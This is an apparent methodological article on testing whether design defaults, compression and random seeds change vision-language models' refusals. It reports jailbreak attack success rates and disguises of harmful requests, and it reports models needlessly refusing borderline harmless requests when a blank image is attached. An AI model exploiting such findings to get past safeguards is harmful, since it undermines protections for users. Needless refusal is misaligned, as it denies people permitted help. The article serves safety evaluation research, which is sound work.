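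*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used a larger design of this type to test five published improvements to small language models. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations twice, with different seeds. Most of the gains added up, but the gain from adding a gate to the attention layers did not. The gate reduced the model's prediction loss by 0.019 when it was the only change, but across the 16 combinations it made the loss 0.002 worse on average, which was within the noise. A developer who tested one change at a time would probably have kept the gate. Sengupta measured only loss on held-out text, so refusals may not show similar interactions.

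### The tokenizer as a separate experiment

The tokenizer does not fit this design. The other three choices change what the language model receives from the image, so all their variants can start from one pretrained language model. But that model has adapted to text split by one tokenizer, so a fair comparison of tokenizers needs a separately pretrained but otherwise identical model for each, as Altıntaş and colleagues did for TokSuite. Two tokenizers and three seeds require six pretraining runs before any image training begins. Each model then needs the same safety training.

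Even then, the variants differ in more than how they split text. A vocabulary of 128,000 entries has about 320 million more parameters in its lookup table than one of 50,000, if each vector has 4,096 numbers. The larger vocabulary also usually turns the same text into fewer tokens, so the developer must choose whether to train the models on equal amounts of text or equal numbers of tokens. The cheapest sensible approach is to use small models and test refusals of text requests first, adding images only if the tokenizer matters.

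### Testing for equal scores

Before a difference in refusals can count as evidence of underspecification, the developer has to show that the variants are equally capable. Finding no statistically significant difference in their scores is a common shortcut, but it isn't enough, because a test with few questions can miss a large gap. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models score around 50% and the analysis ignores that they answered the same problems, their scores must differ by 11 points to reach significance.

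An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first fixes a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then tries to rule out anything bigger. The usual method is two one-sided tests, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains in detail. If d is the observed difference in score and SE its standard error, a large test shows equivalence at the 5% level when both of these hold:

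(d + m) / SE > 1.645

(d − m) / SE < −1.645

The first test rules out a true difference of −m or lower, and the second rules out one of m or higher. Running both tests is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side.

Suppose two variants both score about 77% on a benchmark of 2,000 questions and the margin is one point. If the scores are treated as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error is

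√(2 × 0.77 × 0.23 / 2,000) = 1.33 percentage points

and the 90% interval is about ±2.2 points. This test could not show equivalence even if the two scores were identical.

Because the variants answered the same questions, though, a paired analysis can narrow the interval. Only questions that exactly one variant gets right contribute to the difference in scores. If p is the share of such questions and the scores are close, the standard error is roughly √(p/N) for N questions. With p at 8% on the 2,000 questions, the interval shrinks to ±1.04 points, which is still slightly too wide. With 5,000 questions it is ±0.66. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the improvement from pairing "free" because it requires no extra model runs.

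With 5,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points. If the observed difference is 0.2 points, the two test values are 3.0 and −2.0, and the variants are equivalent. If it is 0.5 points, the second value is −1.25 and the equivalence test fails. An ordinary significance test would not find a difference either, so the result is what Lakens calls undetermined. With 50,000 questions, a difference of 0.5 points would be statistically significant but still well inside the margin, so the variants would be both different and equivalent.

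Two truly equal variants can fail the check even if the interval is narrow enough. On 5,000 questions, they pass only if their observed difference is within 0.34 points of zero, which happens only about 60% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, Lakens's formula, adapted to paired answers, gives N = (1.645 + 1.282)² × p / m² questions.

| Questions on which exactly one variant is correct | 90% interval, 2,000 questions | 90% interval, 5,000 questions | Questions needed for an 80% chance of passing |
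|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | ±1.04 points | ±0.66 points | about 6,900 |
| 12% | ±1.27 points | ±0.81 points | about 10,300 |
| 18% | ±1.56 points | ±0.99 points | about 15,400 |

The 8% figure assumes very similar variants. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, and the median disagreement was 12%. Wang's rule of thumb for typical pairs of models implies about 18% at this level of accuracy. Variants trained separately could fall anywhere in this range, so a developer should measure disagreement on a small sample before deciding how many questions to use.

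Singh also publishes tables of required sample sizes, but the formula behind them gives about a 60% chance of passing, not the stated 80%, so the sizes should be nearly 40% larger. The published sizes are correct for a one-sided test of whether a variant is no more than m points worse than the default. That test may be all a developer needs when deciding whether to replace a default with a safer variant, since a better score would not be a reason to reject the variant.

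### Choosing a margin and avoiding false precision

Auditors must set the margin for equal performance before seeing the data, because otherwise they could choose one that gives the result they want. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differed in how they route text to specialised sub-networks. With a margin of 0.02 in prediction loss, 5 of the 10 pairs were equivalent, and with a margin of 0.03, all 10 were.

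A one-point margin may be too wide for the example above. LLaVA's developers chose their encoder layer for a gain of about that size, so they evidently thought it mattered. A half-point margin would require four times as many questions, more than 27,000 even at 8% disagreement.

Developers rarely state a margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, and none gave one. Ten used only words such as "negligible". Models with the same average score can also differ on individual questions. In the underlying data, the two scores were exactly the same in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

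The standard error may also be too small, because the formula above treats questions as independent and image benchmarks often ask several questions about one picture. In that case, the calculation should treat each picture as a unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied here, the interval of ±0.66 points would widen to between ±1.1 and ±1.6, and the variants would fail the test. One useful check from the paper is to run the whole procedure on two samples of answers from the same model, where any difference it finds must be false.

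Scoring rules can matter more than any of this. In one case, Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output. If one variant tends to phrase its answers differently, a strict rule could show a capability gap that doesn't exist or hide a real one.

Averaging several answers to each question also narrows the interval, as adding questions does. Models often give different answers when asked the same thing twice, and Wang found that this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, pairing and averaging together cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

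Equal averages can hide a gap in one ability, such as reading text in images, so the developer should test each relevant ability separately and require the variants to pass every test. This makes it harder for equal variants to pass, but does not raise the risk of wrongly declaring variants equivalent. If equal variants have an 80% chance of passing each of four independent benchmarks, they would pass all four only 41% of the time.

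### When the scores are not equal

If one variant beats the other on the benchmark by more than the margin, the choice between them is a trade-off. Suppose the default scores three points higher on questions about images and has an attack success rate five points higher. The higher benchmark score is a reason to prefer the default, so this is not underspecification, and the developer has to decide whether the extra capability is worth the extra risk. The safety result is still useful, but it means something different from a gap between two variants whose benchmark scores are within the margin.

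An undetermined result supports neither description. The developer can add questions or report the interval as it stands. Widening the margin is legitimate only before anyone has seen the safety results, because after that the developer could choose a margin that gives the desired answer.

### Compression as another default

Developers can audit compression in the same way. Quantisation stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, and pruning sets many weights to zero. Both make a model cheaper to run, and developers usually judge them by capability scores. Compression needs little or no further training, so variants take little compute to make. It changes finished weights, but people use the compressed model itself, so the test bears directly on that model's safety.

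*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared versions of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 300 items per test. With simple 4-bit quantisation, the score for following explicit instructions fell only from 83.3% to 82.3%, while compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.7% to 53.7%. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, compliance rose from 14.7% to 19.0%. Another compression method, AWQ, lowered compliance on SORRY-Bench to 11.0%.

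The rise in deception is larger than chance would easily produce, but the changes on SORRY-Bench are not. The results also do not show equal capability. With 300 items and no pairing, the one-point fall in instruction following has a 90% interval of about ±5 points, and performance on ordinary user requests fell by 8.3 points. *Silent Alarm*, another paper from 2026, notes that compression can make a model refuse either less or more, so a developer cannot assume the direction.

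*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model on harmful requests. The model coherently refused 39.0% of them, compared with 33.9% after 4-bit quantisation and 22.0% after pruning half the weights. The attack success rate alone would have been misleading. It fell from 61.0% to 56.1% with pruning because the pruned model answered 22.0% of requests with incoherent text, which counts as neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. In separate tests on a smaller LLaVA model, compressing the image encoder and projector also reduced accuracy on all three capability benchmarks, by 2.3 to 3.4 points for quantisation and 5.9 to 7.7 for pruning.

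The choice between two compression methods may be closer to underspecified. Singh compared AWQ with GPTQ, another way of reducing weights to 4 bits, on eight combinations of model and benchmark. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and in five of the eight cases a different random sample was enough to change which method scored higher. A developer who picks the winner of one such comparison may therefore be choosing almost at random. The study did not test whether the two methods preserve refusals equally well.

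## Designing stress tests for safety behaviour

Once two variants have passed the capability check, the developer needs a test of refusals that either could fail. No result could contradict the requirement "the decision to refuse should depend on the request" as worded, because it doesn't specify what else the decision might depend on. D'Amour and colleagues borrow the term "contract" for an explicit statement of how a model should behave that specially designed inputs can prove false.

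To write such a contract, the developer names something that should make no difference, then decides which requests to use, what counts as a refusal and how large a change counts as a failure. For example, a contract might require that attaching a blank image to harmless requests changes the benign refusal rate by less than 5 percentage points. As with benchmark scores, a model passes only if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. Suppose the image changes the decision on 10 of 100 requests, five in each direction. The interval is then about ±5.2 points, so the model would narrowly fail even though its overall refusal rate did not change. With 200 requests and the same share of changed decisions, the interval would be about ±3.7 points and the model would pass.

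In an audit of an architectural default, the developer runs the same stress test on both variants to find out whether safety behaviour changes more in one than in the other.

### Comparing groups of requests

A stratified test divides requests into groups by one feature, such as topic or language, and compares the model's results between groups. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) tested GPT-4o this way, using 91 Kazakh prompts in each of 11 topic categories. The model refused 17.6% of the prompts about sexual content, 8.8% of those about racist content and 5.5% of those about family. The difference between the first two rates is 16 refusals versus 8, which could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). Many of the family prompts ask for help, so a low refusal rate there may be correct.

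Topics are rarely equally harmful, which makes it hard to judge a single model by comparing its responses across topics. The problem is smaller in an audit that compares two model variants, because both get the same prompts and a mild topic is mild for both.

Switching languages can raise one model's refusal rate and lower another's. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports how often models refuse harmful prompts when given different cues about whether they are in real use or being tested. In the deployment condition, Gemma-3-27B refused 71.9% in English and 93.0% in Kannada, while Qwen3-32B refused 80.9% and 63.8%. Averaged over the two models, the refusal rates for the two languages are almost the same. The gap also depends on the cue. When told explicitly that it was being evaluated, Qwen3-32B refused 91.5% in English and 88.9% in Kannada, so a stress test that looks like a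 test could miss most of the gap between languages.

Developers can also stratify by two features at once, such as language and type of harm. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested two open models in ten languages on five types of harm. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English. For privacy, however, the share of acceptable responses in English was about 8 percentage points lower than in the best other language on one model and 14 points lower on the other.

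### Degrading the input

A shifted test changes all the inputs in one specified way and checks whether the average result holds. Typing errors and poor photographs are natural choices for safety tests, because users produce both by accident and neither changes what they want. They could also affect variants differently. A misspelled word splits into different tokens, and *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models in which the encoder's architecture strongly affected its sensitivity to blur, though that comparison did not concern refusals.

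*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026), a study of medical models, uses a design that a developer could adapt. It degrades the image while keeping the text clean, then corrupts the text while keeping the image clean, so any change in the results must come from the input that was altered. The images pass through 15 levels of severity, from clean to completely black. The study adds noise or blur before the model resizes the image, since a bad photograph would already have these flaws at that point. Some versions protect the instruction that tells the model when to abstain, because a typing error there would change the task. In a safety test, the developer would protect the system prompt for the same reason.

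*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) applies blur, noise, compression and shrinking together. The combination is closer to a real low-quality image, but if the results change, nobody can tell which of the four caused the change.

Blur can lower the attack success rate by making a harmful instruction written in the image illegible, so a lower rate on degraded images does not necessarily mean that the model is safer. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) found something similar with driving scenes, where severe degradation sometimes reduced confident but wrong safety judgements because the answers became vague. The developer should therefore also ask each variant to transcribe or describe the degraded image, to check that the variant can still read it.

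### Matched pairs with a blank image

A contrastive test compares a model's answers to each request and to an altered copy of it. If the alterations make the model refuse ten requests it had answered and answer ten it had refused, its refusal rate stays the same, but the test reveals all 20 changes. *PowerBench* (2026) compares matched requests because a single refusal rate partly reflects a model's general strictness.

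In the clearest worked example, *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested four hosted models, which users reach through a company's service, and seven open ones, whose weights anyone can download. They sent each request once as text alone and once with the same text and a plain white image. Every request in a condition came with the same image file, so the image could not carry information about any particular request. They used 100 requests per condition and added no safeguards of their own. Hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make output repeatable, so the team collected both sets of responses for each comparison in the same session.

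The harmless requests included everyday instructions and borderline ones from OR-Bench. The harmful requests also came from OR-Bench. In each table cell, the first figure is for text alone and the second is for text with the blank image.

| Model | Type | Borderline harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hosted | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
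| GPT-4o mini | Hosted | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Hosted | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hosted | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open | 53% → 82% | 2% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open | 38% → 37% | 4% → 7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Open | 72% → 80% | 2% → 2% |
| InternVL3-8B | Open | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Open | 4% → 13% | Not reported |
| Pixtral-12B | Open | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |
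| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Open | 10% → 2% | 37% → 76% |

Three of the four hosted models refused 23 to 51 percentage points more of the borderline requests when the blank image was attached. On everyday instructions, refusals rose by at most 3 points on every model tested except Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where they rose from 1% to 14%. The image therefore mostly affected requests that were already borderline. Qwen3-VL-8B showed a similarly large shift when the team ran it on their own machines, so the effect can occur without a company's filter around the model.

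The image made harmful answers much more common on Pixtral-12B and LLaVA-1.5. On LLaVA, 39 answers to harmful requests changed, all in the harmful direction.

Several open models showed no significant change in refusals, but the test was too small to rule one out. InternVL3-8B newly refused 13 borderline requests and newly answered 6. The 95% interval for the change in its refusal rate runs from about −1 to +15 points, so it would not pass a contract with a 5-point margin.

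### Could the image be a reasonable warning sign?

People may attach images more often when a request is sensitive, so it could be reasonable for a model to be more careful whenever it receives an image. Zhang and colleagues could not measure how often people do this in real use, but they argue that a model following this policy should respond the same way to any uninformative image. Several models did not. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 more requests in 100 with a black image than with a white one of the same size.

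Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on borderline requests was 16 percentage points higher with a blank image 1,536 pixels square than with one 256 pixels square. In a repeat test with white, grey and black squares at four sizes, the refusal rate rose with size for every colour, by 12 to 19 points from smallest to largest.

A larger image also becomes more tokens, so the model might just refuse more as its input gets longer. To check, the team padded the requests with neutral text of about the same length in tokens as the images:

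| Tokens added | Refusals with padded text | Refusals with blank image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 54% |
| About 64 | 47% | 73% |
| About 260 | 50% | 76% |
| About 2,310 | 54% | 86% |

Extra text never raised refusals above the starting level, so length alone cannot explain the effect. The control does not show which property of the image explains it.

Telling the three affected hosted models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the shift. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the image had not affected, the same instruction raised refusals to 47%. Even with no image, a system message telling that model to respond to the text raised refusals from 14% to 24%, and adding that any attached file was only a placeholder raised them to 40%. A test that adds an instruction in one condition therefore needs a neutral instruction in the other, to separate the effect of the wording from the effect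 of having a system message.

### The exact McNemar test

In the comparison of image sizes, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same kind of response to 80 of the 100 requests with both images. It refused 18 with the large image that it had answered with the small one, and did the reverse on 2. The exact McNemar test uses only the 20 requests on which the decision changed. If size made no difference, each of these changes would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of 18 or more out of 20 going towards refusal is

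[C(20,18) + C(20,19) + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = (190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0002

where C(20,18) is the number of ways to choose 18 requests from 20. An equally lopsided result in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles this figure, giving p ≈ 0.0004.

The 80 unchanged requests affect the size of the difference but not the p-value. If 18 of 1,000 requests had changed one way and 2 the other, p would still be 0.0004, but the difference would be only 1.6 percentage points. With five or fewer changes, no result can reach the usual 5% level. On harmful requests, the blank image prevented five harmful answers from GPT-4o mini and caused none, which gives p = 0.063. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it prevented six and caused none, which gives p = 0.031.

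The test detects only a net shift towards or away from refusal. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the word "file" with "image" in the instruction to Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12 requests moved towards refusal and 13 away, so p = 1 even though the decision changed on a quarter of the requests. A developer should therefore report the number of changes in each direction. Some of those changes may be random variation between runs of the same input, so the developer should also repeat the unaltered condition for comparison.

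### Why this does not identify an architectural cause

Like SafeBench, the study compares whole checkpoints (finished sets of weights) and does not isolate an architectural cause. Comparisons within one model family have the same problem. Across three generations of Qwen models, including the image raised refusals of borderline requests by 8, 1 and 28 points, but each release changed the image encoder, the training data and the safety training together.

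The comparison of image sizes comes closest to testing a design choice, because the weights stayed the same. However, a model retrained for a different image size might behave differently.

To isolate a cause, a developer would run the blank-image test on retrained variants that differ in only one design choice. If the image raises the refusal rate by 5 percentage points with one projector and 25 with another, the developer would test the 20-point difference between those shifts and calculate a confidence interval for it. Finding a significant shift in one variant but not the other would not show that the projector matters, because the two shifts could still be nearly equal.

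### A study in which the text mattered most

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested ten open models with every combination of eight image conditions and three kinds of text. The image conditions included no image, a blank square, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture and an image of the harmful request written out. The text was a harmful request, an unrelated harmless one or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown.

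When the text was harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of requests in every image condition. When the text was harmless and had no image, no model refused more than 6.1% of requests. Adding a harmful image to harmless text raised refusal rates to between 3.5% and 41.6%, still far below the rates for harmful text. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text.

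In each model, between 48 and 130 neurons contributed to refusing harmful text. Fixing these neurons at their average values for safe requests lowered refusals of harmful text by 43 points on average. It also lowered refusals by about 20 points when the text was neutral and only the picture was harmful, so the models partly use the same mechanism to refuse harmful text and harmful pictures.

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest, because the studies used different requests. Li and colleagues used ordinary instructions as their harmless requests and kept only harmful requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, so refusals of the harmful requests could hardly rise. Zhang and colleagues also found little change on ordinary instructions. Their large shifts came from borderline requests, which Li and colleagues left out. Even so, the blank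 square raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of harmful text from 85.6% to 95.6% and lowered those of GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking from 79.2% to 71.8%.

The picture matters much more when the text doesn't make clear whether the request is harmful. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% across the models when a neutral instruction accompanied a harmful photograph, but from 62% to 100% when the image showed the harmful request in writing. A developer who tests only clearly harmful text could therefore miss most of the effect of a design choice on the image side.

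### Testing only harmful or only harmless requests

The blank image cuts Claude Sonnet 4.6's attack success rate from 18% to zero but raises its refusals of borderline harmless requests by 51 points, so a developer who tests only harmful requests would see only the apparent improvement. The image more than doubles LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate, but the model would seem slightly more helpful to a developer who tests only harmless requests.

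Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if 1% of requests are harmful, one harmful answer would have to be about 280 times as bad as one needless refusal to justify Claude's shift. This calculation assumes that every harmless request is borderline. Claude didn't refuse more everyday instructions when the image was present, so the figure would be much lower for ordinary traffic.

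### Judge error

Most of these studies use a language model to judge whether a response is a refusal. If this judge makes the same errors in both conditions, those errors largely cancel when the developer subtracts one refusal rate from the other. Errors that differ between conditions can create a difference where none exists.

Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5 mini, against human labels for 100 responses from a related experiment. The judge overstated the refusal rate by 4.1 percentage points for text-only requests and 7.8 points for requests with images. The difference between these errors was about 4 points, with a 95% interval from −8 to +16. An error in that range cannot explain a 51-point shift, but it could account for much of a 23-point one. A second judge from another company, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave similar shifts on a larger set of requests, which makes a judging error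 less likely, though two language models may still make the same mistakes.

Comparisons between languages are more vulnerable to judge error. Vij and colleagues found that their judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of labels in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common error was accepting a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. In *AfriGuard* (2026), one automatic evaluator found low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of the ten African languages, while the team's own evaluator found higher rates. The difference may be partly because the first evaluator cut off long inputs.

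How a stress test defines refusal also affects its results. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) counted 1,743 responses in which a model failed to complete a text as asked. Only 38 were explicit policy refusals, and the rest were softer evasions. If one variant tends to evade and the other to refuse outright, a search for phrases such as "I cannot" will make a difference in style look like a difference in safety. To catch this, people should label a sample of responses from each variant and condition without knowing which one each response came from.

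### Unrepresentative prompts and repeated testing

The first 100 prompts in a file are a representative sample only if the file is in random order. The OR-Bench file of borderline requests is sorted by category, so the first 100 that Zhang and colleagues used covered only deception and harassment, two of its ten topics. They noticed this and repeated the test with 30 prompts from each topic. The shift for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 23 to 34.7 points, while those for Claude and GPT-4o mini changed by less than 3 points. Results also varied widely by topic, with Claude's refusals rising by 80 points on deception and 20 on unethical conduct.

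Running many tests produces false alarms. Of 69 independent tests on models with no real effects, about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Zhang and colleagues ran 69 tests and grouped them by the claim each supported, using the Holm method to correct most groups. This method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Their main group had ten tests, one per model. The four smallest p-values were well below their thresholds. The fifth, for Gemma-3-12B's 9-point rise, was 0.0117, which is above 0.05/6 = 0.0083, so the rise was not significant. LLaVA's fall in benign refusals was also no longer significant after correction.

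The team chose these groups after seeing the data, so the grouping could favour their results. The main results do not depend on the grouping, since they pass even at a threshold of 0.05/69. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which switches the language of separate parts of a prompt, avoids the problem by specifying its main group of six tests in advance.

Picking a model because its result is large creates a similar bias. Zhang and colleagues chose Qwen3-VL-8B for closer study because it had the largest shift of five open models. A result selected that way is probably partly due to luck, so they measured the shift again. The three measurements were 32, 28 and 29 points.

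### Models with no room to change

Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 2% of the plain harmful requests harmfully, so adding a blank image could hardly make it safer. With the image the rate fell to 1%, a difference of one request, which doesn't show that the image has no effect. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, both in plain wording and in three published disguises. Without the image, attack success ranged from 17% to 63%. The image lowered attack success from 17% to 7% on the plain requests and from 52% to 40% on those disguised as set theory. On requests disguised as code, attack success rose from 63% to 73% with the image, which was just short of significance. The team had decided beforehand to count a condition only if its attack success without the image was between 10% and 90%, a rule any audit could adopt.

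A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is too weak to give a harmful answer, as with the pruned LLaVA model. Vij and colleagues saw more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and introduced a "not applicable" label for responses that were neither acceptable nor harmful. A developer can check for this weakness with harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as writing an ordinary business email when the harmful request asks for a fraudulent one. If a variant also fails the harmless tasks, its low attack success rate is not evidence that it refuses more.

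## Separating design effects from random-seed variation

A difference between two variants is hard to interpret without knowing how much runs of the same variant differ. Suppose a developer trains a model twice, once with each of two encoder layers, and measures attack success rates of 12% and 22%. The layer may have caused the 10-point gap, but if a second run of the first variant with a new seed scored 18%, changing the seed alone would have raised the rate by more than half that amount.

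### A worked example with three seeds

In this invented example, the developer trains each variant three times.

| Variant | Attack success in each run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12%, 15%, 18% | 15% |
| B | 17%, 21%, 22% | 20% |

With only one run of each, the developer could have seen a 10-point gap (12% against 22%) or practically none (18% against 17%).

A t-test compares the 5-point difference in means with the variation between runs. The variance is 9 for A and 7 for B, or 8 on average, so the standard error of the difference is √(8/3 + 8/3) = 2.31 points. This gives t = 5/2.31 ≈ 2.2. With six runs and two estimated means, there are 4 degrees of freedom, so p is about 0.10. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 11.4 points, so the layer may make no difference or a very large one. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference, the developer would need six or seven runs of each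 variant.

Testing more prompts does not solve this problem. Suppose each run answered 1,000 prompts and the developer pooled the answers, comparing 15% of 3,000 with 20% of 3,000. If the answers were independent, the gap would be about five standard errors, but that would show only that these six models differ. The developer wants to know whether the next model trained with layer B would also be worse, and for that question the sample size is three runs per variant. In a factorial design with 12 runs per setting and the same variation between runs, a 5-point gap would be more than four standard errors.

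### Variation in one model's answers

Even a single trained model can respond differently to the same request, because it usually picks each token at random. The temperature setting controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 combinations of temperature and sampling seed. A language model labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests did not get the same label all 20 times. The average was 24.9%, and it fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. More than half of the unstable requests therefore moved only between refusal and partial compliance.

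With the temperature fixed at 1.0 and only the seed varying, 13 to 24% of requests changed label. Even at temperature 0, where the seed should not matter, 5 to 12% changed. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in GPU calculations and to the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical responses.

For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label across all 20 settings 92.5% of the time. This slightly overstates the agreement, because each response counts towards the majority it is compared with. Larsen recommends one response per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

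### Variation between fine-tuning runs

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two open models on two sets of harmless instructions. They repeated each combination with five seeds and tested the resulting models on the 440 basic harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

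That 9-point gap includes sampling noise, because the models answered at temperature 0.7. On a test of this size, sampling alone would typically spread five scores over less than 5 points. The training seed therefore probably contributed too, although this gap was the widest of many, which makes it more likely to be unusually large by chance.

The number of runs a developer needs depends on the size of the effect. Fine-tuning substantially increased harmful answers in all four combinations of model and dataset, and a single run would probably have shown this. Raising the temperature had a smaller effect on the Llama models, and Fraser and colleagues note that a team with only one run per setting might have reached a different conclusion there.

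### Repeating pretraining

Neither of these studies repeated pretraining, which usually takes far more compute than the later stages. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 mixtures of text, called data recipes. For each recipe, the collection has three models with 1 billion parameters that differ only in their pretraining seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The team gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. This produced 150 models, all with the same architecture.

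Every model responded to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge model, WildGuard, decided which responses were refusals. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its responses that were not refusals. This rate includes safe compliance, so it is not quite an attack success rate. The team correlated these rates across prompts for every pair of models. A high correlation means the two models tend to refuse the same prompts.

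Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues divided each correlation by √(ρₐρ_b), where ρₐ and ρ_b are the two models' reliabilities. They estimated each model's reliability from how well one half of its responses agreed with the other. For example, a measured correlation of 0.930 between two models that each have a reliability of 0.945 becomes 0.930/0.945 = 0.984.

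| What the two models share | Correlation | Correlation after removing general effects | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% |

Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes.

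Any two models would partly agree, because some jailbreak wordings work on almost every model and almost every model refuses certain requests. The third column corrects for these general effects. It covers 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 91 reusable jailbreak wordings with one of 300 harmful requests. After this correction, models from different runs had much less in common. The last column counts a jailbreak as reliable if at least 90% of responses to it were not refusals.

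Judge errors are unlikely to explain the whole result. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four of the models without knowing which model wrote them. Using their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.635 for a shared pretraining run and 0.479 for separate runs. The gap of 0.156 is smaller than the 0.203 from the judge's labels on the same responses, but its 95% interval (0.036 to 0.294) excludes zero.

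### How often a model fails and which prompts make it fail

The data recipe had a much larger effect on a model's overall non-refusal rate than on which prompts worked. Chang and colleagues treated each model's overall rate as an average plus three independent contributions, from the data recipe, the pretraining run and the order of the safety training. The variances of independent contributions add up, so each has a share of the total:

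| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Share of variance | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 3.5 points | 49% | 12 to 70% |
| Base model (pretraining run) | 2.7 points | 32% | 16 to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 2.1 points | 19% | 11 to 37% |

The shares are corrected for judge errors, but the standard deviations are not. The intervals are wide, and the ranking depends on the judge. With Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, the shares were 23%, 49% and 28%. For harmless requests, the pretraining run accounted for 72% of the variance and the data recipe for 12%. A difference in how often two separately pretrained variants refuse harmless requests could therefore easily come from the seed.

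Sampling added only 0.15 points, because each model's rate averages about 64,000 responses. If each rate averaged one response to each of 100 similar prompts, sampling would add nearly 4 points.

These figures also show how many runs a comparison needs. If a developer uses n pretraining runs per recipe and gives each one m rounds of safety training, the standard error of the recipe's average rate is

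√(2.7²/n + 2.1²/(nm))

Estimating a recipe's score from one model gives a standard error of 3.4 points, so the difference between two recipes with one model each has a standard error of 4.9 points. Three pretraining runs per recipe reduce that to 2.8. Four safety-training runs on one base model per recipe reduce it only to 4.1, because they don't reduce the variation from pretraining. Each safety-training run takes about 30 GPU-hours, compared with 745 for one of the team's own pretraining runs. When Chang and colleagues compared recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged by the averages of all six models per recipe.

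An attacker cares more about which prompts work. The most effective of the 91 wordings was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. Failure patterns were distinctive enough for the team to match all 75 models from one round of safety training to their counterparts from the other. With 50 random prompts, the team still matched 98%.

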